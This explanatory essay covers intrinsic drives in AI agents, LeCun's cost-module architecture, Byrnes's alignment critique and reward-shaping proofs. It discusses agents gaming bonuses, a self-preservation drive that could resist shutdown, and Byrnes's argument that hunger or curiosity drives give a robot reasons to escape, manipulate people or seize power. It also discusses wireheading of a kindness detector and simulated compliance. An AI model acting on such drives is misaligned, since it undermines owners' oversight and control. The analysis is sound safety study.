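# Built-in curiosity, novelty and empowerment drives in AI agents that also take goals from outside

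## Built-in drives and supplied goals

An AI agent is a program, sometimes with a robot body, that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Most agents pursue whatever goal a person gives them. Some also have a built-in drive, a fixed part of the agent that scores situations by its own standard regardless of that goal. Engineers have built drives that reward an agent for meeting surprises, reaching places it has seldom visited, having control over its surroundings, or keeping an internal quantity such as battery charge near a set level. They usually add curiosity and novelty drives to help the agent learn. It is less clear whether a drive added to help ends up working as a second goal that nobody would find by reading the task, and how such a goal would affect the way the agent explores and how much power it seeks.

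### One robot, two rewards

A goal input is the channel through which a user or designer tells an agent what to achieve. A household robot might get a sentence from its owner, such as "tidy the living room", while other agents get a picture of the desired result or just a score. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, somebody has to turn the instruction into numbers. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan et al., 2025) describes the simplest way, which is to give the agent 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. A robot that must put away forty objects before it receives its first 1 will learn very slowly, so designers often reward it for getting closer to the goal instead. Both are forms of task reward, which the technical literature calls extrinsic reward. The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses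 an action in each situation. Learning adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the robot can expect in future, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total.

Now suppose the designer also gives the robot a curiosity reward. Whenever it meets something it predicts badly, say a drawer of unfamiliar objects, a module inside the robot issues extra reward. It may seem odd that a robot could reward itself. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, clears this up: the "agent" of the theory is only the learning component, and the part that hands out reward can sit elsewhere in the same machine, much as an animal's reward circuits sit inside its brain. The learning component handles both kinds of reward in the same way. It receives one number:

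total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

Intrinsic reward is the score that the built-in drive produces, and β is its weight. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses this form of the formula. Yu and colleagues use a weighted average, with λ on the intrinsic reward and 1 − λ on the task reward, which is equivalent (β = λ/(1 − λ)) as long as the task's weight is not zero.

The weight β can determine whether the robot does what its owner asked. Suppose a tidy room is worth 10, the drawer yields 1 unit of curiosity reward a minute for thirty minutes, and the robot has time for only one of them. At a weight of 0.1, the drawer is worth 3 and the robot tidies. At 0.5, it is worth 15 and the robot stays at the drawer, even though the owner's instruction is the same. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most methods use a fixed, hand-tuned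 weight. Designers can also let the weight shrink over time, an option that Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) build into their version of the formula in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They also offer another reading of the sum, in which the agent maximises task reward subject to a minimum quota of exploration. Under that reading, the agent must still meet the quota when exploring doesn't help with the task.

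Adding a curiosity reward to an external reward goes back at least to *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), one of the papers that founded artificial curiosity. Schmidhuber defined curiosity as the desire to improve a "world model", a component that predicts how the environment will react. An earlier design, in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991), rewarded the controller whenever the model's prediction was wrong. Such a controller gets stuck on random things that will never become predictable, which researchers now call the noisy-TV problem. The newer system therefore rewarded improvement in the reliability of predictions, and added that reward to any external reward with no adjustable weight. In a partly random simulated world of 100 states, its prediction errors fell up to ten times faster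 than under random search. The experiment measured only the quality of the world model, so it could not show what happens when curiosity and a task compete. But Schmidhuber already wrote of a "curiosity goal" that may exist alongside other, "pre-wired" goals.

The idea began in psychology. Barto recounts that in 1950 Harry Harlow found that rhesus monkeys would work at mechanical puzzles for hours without a reward, and that Robert White and Daniel Berlyne later argued that curiosity and play are as basic as hunger.

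### The main drives

Designers have tried many intrinsic rewards since. Most belong to one of these families:

- A prediction-error reward pays for observations that differ from what the agent's own model predicted. The bigger the miss, the bigger the reward.
- A novelty bonus pays for states the agent has seldom visited. In one common form the bonus is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of visits so far, so a tenth visit pays a tenth as much as the first.
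- An information-gain reward pays for the amount by which an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. Caron and colleagues proved that such rewards shrink to zero once the agent is sure enough.
- Empowerment pays for being where the agent's actions have a lot of influence on what happens next, which researchers measure in bits. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, glosses it as keeping one's options open.
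- A homeostatic drive pays for bringing an internal quantity, such as fuel or temperature, back towards a set level, and stops paying there. Barto traces it to the psychologist Clark Hull, who held in the 1940s that all behaviour ultimately serves to reduce bodily needs.

The novelty bonus shrinks as the agent revisits a place, and the information-gain reward shrinks as the agent learns. Empowerment does not fade in either way because, according to *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), it favours places where the agent has the most control, regardless of how uncertain or familiar they are. A robot that has learned everything about a room with six open doors still receives a high empowerment reward for standing in it.

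Psychologists would object to calling homeostatic drives "intrinsic". In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan complain that engineers confuse the word with "internal". Hunger arises inside the body, but a hungry animal looks for food to fix a deficit, whereas a curious one looks for surprising situations whatever they are about. The distinction is useful in psychology but matters less to the owner of a household robot, because the robot interrupts its assigned task whether it leaves to recharge its battery or to inspect a drawer. The term "built-in drive" covers both homeostatic drives and curiosity.

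### Where a drive can sit

Two robots with the same curiosity formula can behave quite differently, depending on when the formula does its work.

In some agents, a planner takes the drive into account every time it chooses an action. Caron and colleagues built one that looks ahead using a learned model of the world and counts expected information gain alongside task reward when it compares courses of action. Active inference, a theory of mind and brain that some engineers use to build agents, also makes the drive part of planning. As Kiefer explains it, the agent scores each plan by adding how far the plan leads to outcomes the agent is built to prefer (these can work as homeostatic set points) to how much it expects to learn on the way. A robot of this kind scores the drawer as one of its options, and changing β changes the robot's behaviour at the next decision.

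Other agents have the drive only during training. The trainer adds the bonus to the reward, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy, and engineers then ship the policy without the bonus. A household robot trained this way no longer computes curiosity, but it may keep habits it learned from the bonus. Caron and colleagues warn that a bonus that never fades can bias the trained policy away from the best one for the task. A robot trained with such a bonus might open every drawer it passes, even though it no longer gets a bonus for doing so. Whether it would pick out the drawers with surprising contents depends on what it learned in training.

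Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, think only the planner kind counts as curiosity, because a curious agent must choose each action based on what it expects, when choosing, to learn from it. They say that most agents built on language models fail this standard because they try varied things without using an estimate of what they would learn to guide the choice. One reply is that language models do learn from the text in front of them during a session. The paper grants much of this but answers that better predictions are not enough if they do not affect what the agent looks at next. The test they propose can be used without agreeing on what counts as curiosity. Researchers offer the agent actions of similar value for the task, see whether it prefers the more informative one, then switch off the intrinsic signal and see whether the preference disappears.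 If the preference persists, either the drive has already shaped the policy or the preference came from something else.

A designer can also give a language model a drive through the text it receives, for example by writing that it should be inquisitive. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar by putting short motivating or demotivating sentences in front of tasks given to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, all now well behind the leading ones. When a model had to choose between two tasks, attaching a promise of $1,000 or a threat of punishment to one made the model more likely to choose it, and calling a task futile made the model strongly avoid it. Demotivating text also reduced effort and quality in all five models, while encouragement had mixed effects. None of the sentences asked for curiosity or control, so the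 study shows only that a line of text unrelated to a task's content can shift what a model chooses to do. A drive written this way lasts as long as the text stays in the model's context. It arrives through the same channel as the goal, so anyone who can read the full prompt can see it, but users who see only their own message cannot.

### Ends and means

Philosophers and AI researchers distinguish terminal goals, which are ends in themselves, from instrumental goals, which are means to other goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes this distinction and adds that what counts as terminal can depend on one's philosophical starting point. For the robot's designer, curiosity is normally instrumental, because a robot that knows the house will tidy it better. But the reward formula doesn't include that reason. The robot gets the curiosity bonus whether or not what it learns ever helps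 with tidying, so a robot that maximises total reward treats the knowledge as worth having either way.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example of how much harm can result from rewarding a means to a goal. An agent moves among three states. In the common state, where it usually spends a long time, it receives no reward. The next state is a stepping stone, where it receives −1 per step. The stepping stone leads to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. The best policy always moves on. Suppose someone changes the stepping stone's reward to a modest M/20 because that state tends to lead to the goal. If M is 100 and a round trip takes about a hundred steps, making the trip repeatedly earns roughly 1 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step under the altered reward, so the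 agent stays there. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get.

The paper proves that in this example even a slight mixing of ends and means leads to that result, provided the goal is valuable and rare enough. The theorem covers only the example, but its authors expect the same trouble wherever the real goal is hard to revisit and the means is easy to revisit but gives little reward in itself. Tidying fits this description well, since a room needs it perhaps once a day and the drawers are always there. However, the stepping stone in the example gives reward forever, while a drawer stops being interesting, so the comparison is closer for empowerment than for information gain. Potential-based shaping, a special kind of bonus, leaves the optimal policy unchanged by design.

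"Drive" has another meaning in this literature. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) cites Steve Omohundro, who in 2008 called self-protection a "drive" of goal-directed systems. He meant something an agent would adopt as a means because it helps with almost any goal. Unlike a built-in drive, it doesn't need to be installed by anyone.

### Three tests for a hidden terminal goal

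Watching an agent do something rarely reveals why it does it. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a child who does homework thoroughly, who might be doing it to avoid punishment, to get a good job one day, or for fun. To tell these motives apart, an observer has to find situations where they would lead to different behavior. Three questions are most useful for identifying a built-in drive.

Comparing an agent with an identical one whose drive weight, β, is zero shows whether it gives up task reward for the drive. The comparison must cover a long enough period, because some exploration eventually earns back the reward it loses at first. A robot that opens cupboards to find out where the toys go loses a few minutes today but saves time all week, and a robot with no curiosity module might sensibly do the same. Economists call this benefit the value of information, and only exploration beyond what it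 justifies counts as giving up reward. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* warns that a badly weighted drive can leave an agent with less task reward than it would have earned without one. However, a low score does not prove that the agent has a second goal, since an agent that has learned badly also loses reward. A drive so weak that it only breaks ties will not reduce task reward.

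Persistence means that the agent keeps acting on the drive when doing so no longer helps the task. Barto reports the version of this test that persuaded psychologists. If an animal values something only because it used to predict food, the value wears off once the food stops coming. Animals stay drawn to the chance to explore even when it isn't paired with food, which is good evidence that they value exploring for itself. The test for the robot would be to wait until it knows where everything belongs and then see whether it still goes to the drawers.

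A pause in a built-in drive does not show whether the drive is only a means to the supplied goal. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, point out that curiosity about a particular question ends when the question is answered. Their example is a reader who finishes a novel and goes straight back to the bookshop for another. Hunger also stops after a meal, and few people would call eating a mere means for that reason. Whether the drive is only a means depends on whether the agent returns to it when the task gives it no reason to.

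The last question is whether the agent gathers resources or control for the drive's sake. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. If so, a drive that works as a terminal goal should also produce such reasons. The robot might store more charge than tidying requires, or prop doors open to reach rooms nobody mentioned. Tidying also takes charge and open doors, so the experimenter has to hold the task fixed, vary β, and compare the agent's behavior. This test is nearly uninformative for empowerment, because that drive rewards control directly, and an agent that gains control may show only that the drive works.

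This is probably the hardest of the three tests for a leftover habit to pass. A policy can keep opening drawers out of habit for as long as it runs, even when doing so puts it at some disadvantage. If it prepares in advance to open more drawers, using a route that never came up in training, it looks much more like it is pursuing a goal.

A drive is hidden, in the sense used here, when the goal input alone would not predict the behaviour. The manual may still list the curiosity module and its weight, so the term does not imply deceit by the robot or its maker. From "tidy the living room", an owner could work out that the robot will open the toy cupboard and recharge when its battery runs low, because tidying needs both, but not that it will spend the evening at a drawer. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) raises the possibility, without an experiment, that an agent with a real interest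 of its own might settle on something useless or far from the request, and might even escape human control. The paper treats today's curiosity rewards as only an approximation of such an interest. Amayuelas and colleagues describe how to weigh a curiosity signal against the assigned job as still an open problem for agents that act through language and software tools.

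## Designs with fixed drives beside a task input

A designer who adds a drive's score to a task's score still has to decide what turns a person's request into a score, what may change the weights, and which parts of the agent consult the drive when it acts. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) is the best-known attempt to answer these questions on paper. In this position paper, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was then at Meta, proposed a machine driven by "intrinsic objectives" rather than external rewards. He expected that working out the details would probably take many years.

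### LeCun's architecture

The design has six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the agent's sensors.
- The world model predicts which states would follow from a sequence of actions.
- The cost module gives each state, real or imagined, a single number that LeCun glosses as discomfort. One part of it, the intrinsic cost, never changes. The other part, the critic, learns to predict how much intrinsic cost lies ahead.
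- Short-term memory stores past states with their intrinsic costs, and the critic learns from these records.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
- The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

When the household robot's owner asks for a tidy living room, the configurator would prepare the other modules for tidying, and the actor would propose some movements. The world model would predict the results, the cost module would add up the predicted discomfort, and the actor would revise the plan to reduce it. The robot would carry out the first movement or two and then plan again. Minimising a cost is equivalent to maximising a reward with the sign changed, but LeCun's agent differs from most reinforcement learning agents in having the cost function inside it. It can therefore calculate how to improve a plan before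 moving, whereas an agent whose reward comes from outside can only discover that reward by trying things.

The built-in drives are in the intrinsic cost module. LeCun suggests that the cost should rise when the battery is low, heat is dangerous or too much force acts on the robot's body. It should fall when the agent meets new situations, affects the world, is with people or sees their joy. LeCun describes the agent's "ultimate goal" as minimising intrinsic cost over the long run. The later *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) keeps this arrangement, with a hard-wired cost for basic needs and a configurator that switches the agent between tasks.

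The owner's request comes in at a lower level. The total cost of a state s is

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Each IC is a fixed drive. Each TC is a trainable part of the critic, and LeCun imagines that some could measure how far the world is from a desired condition, such as a nut sitting on its screw. The configurator sets the agent a task by choosing the weights u and v. A task therefore adds to a fixed cost, or changes the balance within it, but doesn't replace it. The u weights play the same role as β in the reward formula, except that a part of the agent resets them as tasks change. LeCun's list of things that might feel good to the agent includes "fulfilling a particular program", which could make following instructions a drive in its own right, but he doesn't develop the idea.

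How much the drives interfere with a task depends on how far the configurator may turn them down. If it can set curiosity's weight to zero while the robot tidies, curiosity won't compete with tidying, but the configurator could presumably also switch off the terms that stop the robot from hurting people. If the weights can't go to zero, the drives compete to some degree with every task the owner sets. LeCun saw part of this problem. He warns that complex adjustment of the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives hard to control, including any that serve as safety guardrails, and he suggests using only simple weights to adjust it. He doesn't say how low the weights may go. He also insists that neither learning nor outside interference may alter the intrinsic cost, but changing the weights still changes how much each fixed term affects the robot's behavior.

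The configurator's own objective is also unclear. If it learned by minimising the same weighted total, it could succeed by lowering the weights on whichever terms were high, so it needs some other standard. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. He describes it in less detail than any other module, although it would decide between the owner's task and the drives.

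In LeCun's design, drives can affect the agent's actions through planning or through habits learned from earlier plans. Planning is slow, so the agent trains faster policies to copy the planner's choices. These policies go directly from perception to action without using the world model or the cost. An agent that learned to stop at drawers out of curiosity could therefore keep doing so after curiosity's weight is reduced, until it retrains the policy or the configurator steers it elsewhere.

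LeCun includes curiosity to give the world model more varied situations to learn from, which doesn't require the planner to act on curiosity while it does a job. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) instead uses one shared world model for two separate decision-makers. An exploration head learns from intrinsic reward, a task head learns from predicted task reward, and neither changes the shared model when it trains on imagined experience. The task head never receives a bonus for novelty. Curiosity can still affect it through what the world model has learned, but a robot running on its task head would have no standing reason to prefer the drawer.

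### From drives to guardrails

LeCun's later descriptions give the task a more prominent place. His slides for a 2023 talk list a task objective, which measures the distance to a goal, separately from an unchangeable guardrail objective (LeCun, 2023). The intrinsic cost still appears in the slides' architecture diagram. Two years later, Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving machines something like maternal instincts, and LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own plan. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* quotes his wish for machines that can act only "towards completing objectives we give them", within guardrails. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, his guardrails included empathy, subservience to humans, and simple rules such as not running people over. He called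 these hard-coded objectives the equivalent of instincts and drives in animals.

This is a change from the 2022 text, at least in emphasis. An agent that can only pursue objectives people give it could not spend an evening at the drawer. A robot can fully satisfy a rule against swinging its arm near people by keeping still, but a curious robot that keeps still runs out of new things to see. Simple prohibitions therefore give a robot few reasons to leave its task. Empathy is less like a prohibition, because a robot that lowers its cost by making people happy can always find more people to cheer up.

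LeCun still gives curiosity a role in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation in which he and Manyika discuss machines that plan towards a target state a person has specified. Asked about curiosity, he answers that a machine should be able to judge how reliable its own predictions are, and should try actions whose outcomes it is unsure of in order to correct its model. He is describing a policy for learning, and doesn't say whether the same machine would explore in the middle of a job. He expects people to remain the boss and to tell AI systems what to work on.

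LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), is now working on the world-model part of this programme. It has raised $1.03 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), and is aiming at uses such as robotics and industrial control. A company statement reprinted in Conffab's *AMI Labs real world real intelligence* describes agents that plan "to accomplish a task, subject to safety guardrails". This description is closer to the one in the 2023 slides than to that of a machine whose ultimate goal is its own comfort.

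In October 2026, LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. He said the agents were doing what people had asked and their enclosures had failed to contain them (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Even if he is right, we can't learn much about his own design from these cases, because by his account the trouble came from assigned tasks, not built-in drives.

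### Needs in cognitive architectures

Another tradition puts needs at the centre. A cognitive architecture is a blueprint for a whole mind rather than one skill, and several include a module for motivation. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) adapts that tradition to agents that work mainly by talking. It builds on MicroPsi, Joscha Bach's model of motivation, and its relative OpenPsi. In OpenPsi, needs determine what the agent pursues, while "modulators" such as arousal and focus determine how.

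The needs in the new design suit a conversation and include competence, reduction of uncertainty, affiliation, nurturing and legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits). Each need is homeostatic, with a target band, and the urge to act grows sharply as the need moves further from that band. Mikeda and Goertzel say they don't want an agent that maximises nurturing forever, "like some pathological caretaker". LeCun's paper sets no such limit on curiosity or company, although its battery term naturally works that way.

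In Mikeda and Goertzel's design, the user's request is something the agent perceives. Suppose a user asks their example agent, ResearchAgent, to summarise the literature on memory consolidation during sleep. Because the request is vague, the agent's need to reduce uncertainty rises sharply, and it decides to ask a clarifying question before it searches. A user would probably welcome the question, but the agent asks it to meet its own needs for competence, legitimacy and less uncertainty. Mikeda and Goertzel present this as an advantage over asking out of politeness. None of the eight goals they list for ResearchAgent is simply to do what the user asked. Competence comes closest, and the list also includes curiosity and novelty.

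The design also includes an explicit drive for self-preservation, taken from MetaMo, a mathematical framework that places two "overgoals" above the ordinary goals. Individuation favours a stable identity and safe limits, and transcendence favours exploration and growth. Whether individuation would lead to power-seeking depends on what the agent thinks it should preserve. In the meditation guide that serves as the paper's other example, individuation means keeping a steady role and style, which is fairly harmless. An agent that interpreted individuation as staying switched on would have a built-in reason to resist shutdown, even if survival didn't help with its other goals.

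Legitimacy is supposed to hold all this in check, because strong objections have "veto-like force" in the scoring rule. For each goal, the agent takes the geometric mean of the considerations in favour of an action, multiplies it by (1 − D) for each objection D, and weights the result. It then adds up the results for all the goals. As written, this formula doesn't guarantee a veto, because an objection of 1 reduces only its own goal's score to zero. If curiosity and legitimacy have equal weight, a reckless search that scores 0.9 on curiosity and 0 on legitimacy beats a modest one that scores 0.4 on both, by 0.9 to 0.8. A designer could fix this by entering serious objections under every goal or by ruling out illegitimate actions before scoring.

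Earlier systems combine the user's goal and the agent's motives differently. Mikeda and Goertzel review the classic belief-desire-intention architecture, which represents an agent's desires clearly but doesn't explain where they come from, and CLARION, which combines quick motivational signals with slower explicit goals. Among agents built on language models, Generative Agents derive their apparent goals from what the model infers from its memories, D2A represents desires as text prompts, and Inner Thoughts reduces motivation to a single number. Mikeda and Goertzel's design would instead store needs as persistent variables that a person can inspect. This would help with the worry about hidden goals, since an engineer could look up which need had prompted an action. But they admit that a system might learn to simulate compliance while pursuing something else. Their design isn't a complete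 working system, so there is no evidence yet about how such an agent would behave.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), wrote the most detailed criticism of LeCun's cost module, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He begins with the familiar claim that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to stay in operation and gain control, then examines three of LeCun's proposed drives.

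A robot with a hunger drive, whose cost function rises as its battery runs down, may work out that people might not recharge it. It then has a reason to charm them into recharging it or, better, to get into a position where it can recharge without asking. A robot with a pain term similarly has a reason to prevent people from hurting it. A curious robot may predict that people won't give it enough interesting things to do, which gives it a reason to find its own without permission. In each case, the agent can reduce the risk of depending on people by gaining power.

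LeCun's agent predicts future costs and chooses plans that reduce them. LeCun suggests that it could also use its model of itself as a template for modelling other agents, so it might well predict what its owner will do. If it foresees a flat battery, a plan that secures its power supply scores better on the battery term, other things being equal. This gives the agent a reason to escape, but it will do so only if it plans far enough ahead, finds an action that works, and has no other cost that outweighs the benefit.

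Suppose the robot loses 100 points if its battery goes flat, and it estimates a 10% chance that nobody will recharge it. Securing its own power supply then avoids an average loss of 10 points, so it will do so if the effort and any guardrail penalties total less than 10. With a very reliable owner, the chance might be 0.1%, and the average loss falls to 0.1 points. Even a small penalty for disobedience would then be enough to stop the robot from securing its own supply.

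That supports one reply Byrnes considers, which is that people should simply treat their AIs well. This reply works best for hunger, because charging the battery ends it and the owner can make charging routine. Curiosity is harder to satisfy. Once the robot has been through all the drawers, the house offers it less and less that is new, however kind the owner is, so it gains more by getting out. The argument is therefore strongest for a drive that keeps needing new material and that the configurator can't switch off.

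People also have hunger, pain and curiosity, and many are good colleagues. Byrnes attributes this to their other drives, such as kindness and a wish to follow norms. Sociopaths feel hunger, pain and curiosity too, but treating them kindly doesn't make them kind in return. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks good treatment is enough, but it doesn't show that an agent without kindness would turn on its owner. Such an agent might lack the opportunity or find cooperation easier.

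A designer could instead delete the troublesome drives. Byrnes objects that curiosity is plausibly essential for the AI to work at all, a claim about advanced agents that needs its own evidence. The layout with two separate heads weakens his objection somewhat, because a designer might keep curiosity for training and leave it out of the planner that does the owner's work. But Byrnes also argues that useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same reasons to gain control. If so, deleting curiosity doesn't solve the problem, because the problem isn't limited to built-in drives. A built-in drive does, however, accompany every task, including a harmless one like tidying, and remain after the task is finished.

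### The missing social drives

LeCun's paper also proposes that the agent should enjoy human company and dislike human pain, which would counter the unsocial drives. Byrnes thinks these social drives are the weakest part of the plan. The paper describes them in a few phrases and doesn't explain how to compute them, so he had to guess at an implementation. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby human is joyful or in pain. Engineers then train a network to predict the scores, freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost module.

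A network like that could give its best score to a scene of people strapped into beds on heroin drips, praising the machine that keeps them there. Byrnes argues that the network has to judge situations far from anything its trainers labelled, as does the critic when it estimates the cost of an unprecedented plan, though he doesn't predict this exact outcome. The planner also searches for low-cost states, including those the network scores well by mistake. It might edit a film of happy people until some odd texture produced an absurdly good score. This would be a kind of wireheading, in which an agent triggers a signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to measure.

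The planner looks for whatever lowers the cost, so it will favour errors of this sort if it can find them. Whether it would find any, and whether they would be dangerous, depends on how good the network is and how widely the agent can search. Byrnes's heroin example also depends on his guess about the implementation.

A commenter on the post pointed out one likely mistake in that guess. LeCun's cost module reads a description of the world produced by the perception module, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might make the labelled scenes easier to generalise from, but he replied that the agent's internal description of the world keeps changing as it learns, while the module that reads it must stay the same. A frozen kindness detector could then end up reading a description whose meaning has changed. This seems to be a real tension in the 2022 design. A battery gauge avoids the problem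 because it reads a physical sensor, so the self-regarding drives would be more dependable than the social ones.

One other commenter treated "immutable" as an extreme case of learning slowly and suggested slowing down the higher levels of the world model as well, perhaps so much that they barely change in five years. Interpretability tools and a separate "altruism controller" could then keep up. That would address the changing code, but the agent would learn its most abstract ideas very slowly, which is a serious drawback in a design meant to learn like a human. Another commenter proposed that the agent should predict how people today would judge an outcome if they were properly informed and free from manipulation, but granted that it could still be hard to make an AI pursue that standard, even one that understood it. A third doubted that a physically fixed module would help much, since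 an agent could still arrange what it sees or remembers so that the module never registers anything bad.

Byrnes finds it easy to think of changes that would make LeCun's proposal less bad, and says some of his own ideas might possibly produce an AI that doesn't want to kill people. But he knows of no proposal that gives strong reason to expect that. He thinks a solution probably exists, because human brains produce kindness some of the time, though he adds that this might require growing up in a human body among humans. He differs most from LeCun on the order of work, and would halt the rest of such a research programme until somebody had solved the motivation problem.

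LeCun's more recent talk of guardrails partly answers this, since an agent that acts only on the objectives people give it would have no hunger or curiosity to satisfy. But his guardrails include subservience and empathy, which raise the same question about what code to write. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that his plan has too few specifics to criticise properly and that AI companies have no way to make the systems they train care about guardrails. The second objection applies less to LeCun's design, because he wants to write the guardrails by hand instead of training them, but it still applies wherever a guardrail relies on a trained network to recognise something like suffering.

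Byrnes has since called for a research field of "reward function design". He complains that long textbooks on reinforcement learning spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and nearly all their other pages on how to maximise it, and that neuroscientists interested in AI similarly neglect the brain's innate drives. He wants people to invent new kinds of reward for machines and to work out how the brain's drives lead humans, at least sometimes, to compassion and norm-following. He counts curiosity rewards among the few ideas the field has so far.

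## Proofs about when a bonus changes the optimal policy

Researchers have exact answers to the question of which bonuses a designer can add to a task reward without changing the policy that is best for the task. They took up the question because bonuses kept backfiring. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) collects several cases. A soccer-playing robot that earned a reward for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. A bicycle-riding robot that earned a reward for moving towards a goal rode in small circles near the goal and never reached it. In both cases the designer meant the bonus to guide the agent, but the agent found a way to keep collecting it indefinitely.

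### Work or the screen

Suppose an agent is in a room where it earns a task reward of 1 for every step it works. A screen next door shows endless random noise. The agent can't predict the noise, so its curiosity module gives it a bonus of 2 on the step that takes it to the screen and on every step it stays there. As before, β is the weight on the bonus.

The agent also discounts the future. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward is worth 0.9 of its face value if it comes one step later, 0.81 if it comes two steps later, and so on. Working forever is therefore worth

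1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

and watching the screen forever is worth 2β × 10 = 20β. The screen wins once β is greater than 0.5. At 0.49 the optimal policy is to work forever, and at 0.51 it is never to work at all.

### The shaping theorem

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of bonus can never change the optimal policy. The designer gives every state s a fixed score φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

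F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it leaves.

In the example, let φ be 2 at the screen and 0 in the room. Going to the screen gives a bonus of 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, and each further step there gives 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. Discounted to the moment of entry, these later bonuses add up to −0.2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −0.2 × 9 = −1.8, so the total bonus for staying at the screen forever is zero. An agent that enters and immediately leaves gets 1.8 and then −2, which is discounted to −1.8, so its total is also zero. Work is still worth 10, so the agent should work.

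The general proof works in the same way. Let the agent pass through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its total discounted bonus is

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

Multiplying out gives

−φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) − γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) − γ²φ(s₂) + …

In the discounted sum of bonuses, every term after the first cancels with its neighbour. If the potentials are bounded, discounting shrinks the remaining final term to zero, so the total is −φ(s₀). This total depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. The bonus therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy without the bonus is also the best with it. The same sum works from any later state, so the best action in each state doesn't change either. Multiplying φ by the bonus weight β gives another potential, so the result holds at any weight.

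Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other kind of bonus based on single moves is safe in every environment. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) adapt their argument in *BAMDP Shaping*. If a bonus isn't of this form, then on some move it is larger or smaller by Δ than any potential would allow. One can then build an environment in which the task reward favours one action by only half of Δ, so that adding the bonus makes another action optimal. A bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular environment, as the plain curiosity bonus is at a weight of 0.3, but the designer has to know the environment to be sure. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem to describe every change to a reward function that leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

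A potential-based bonus can't change the best policy, but it can change how fast an agent finds that policy, for better or worse, as Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) point out in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora considers a common kind of learner that keeps a running estimate of how much reward will follow each action. For this learner, adding the bonus leads to the same updates throughout learning as leaving it out and starting with different estimates, set by the potential. The bonus therefore acts as an initial guess about which places are good, which experience then corrects, and this makes it very unlike a second terminal goal.

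### Bonuses that depend on the past

Ordinary curiosity bonuses fall outside the theorem for two reasons. They reward the agent for being in a state and never subtract that reward later, as with the screen. They also depend on the agent's history, so the same move can bring a smaller bonus later, which no fixed table of potentials can reproduce. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes this as a general mismatch between the classical guarantee, which assumes constant potentials, and current systems, in which novelty fades and predictive models improve during training.

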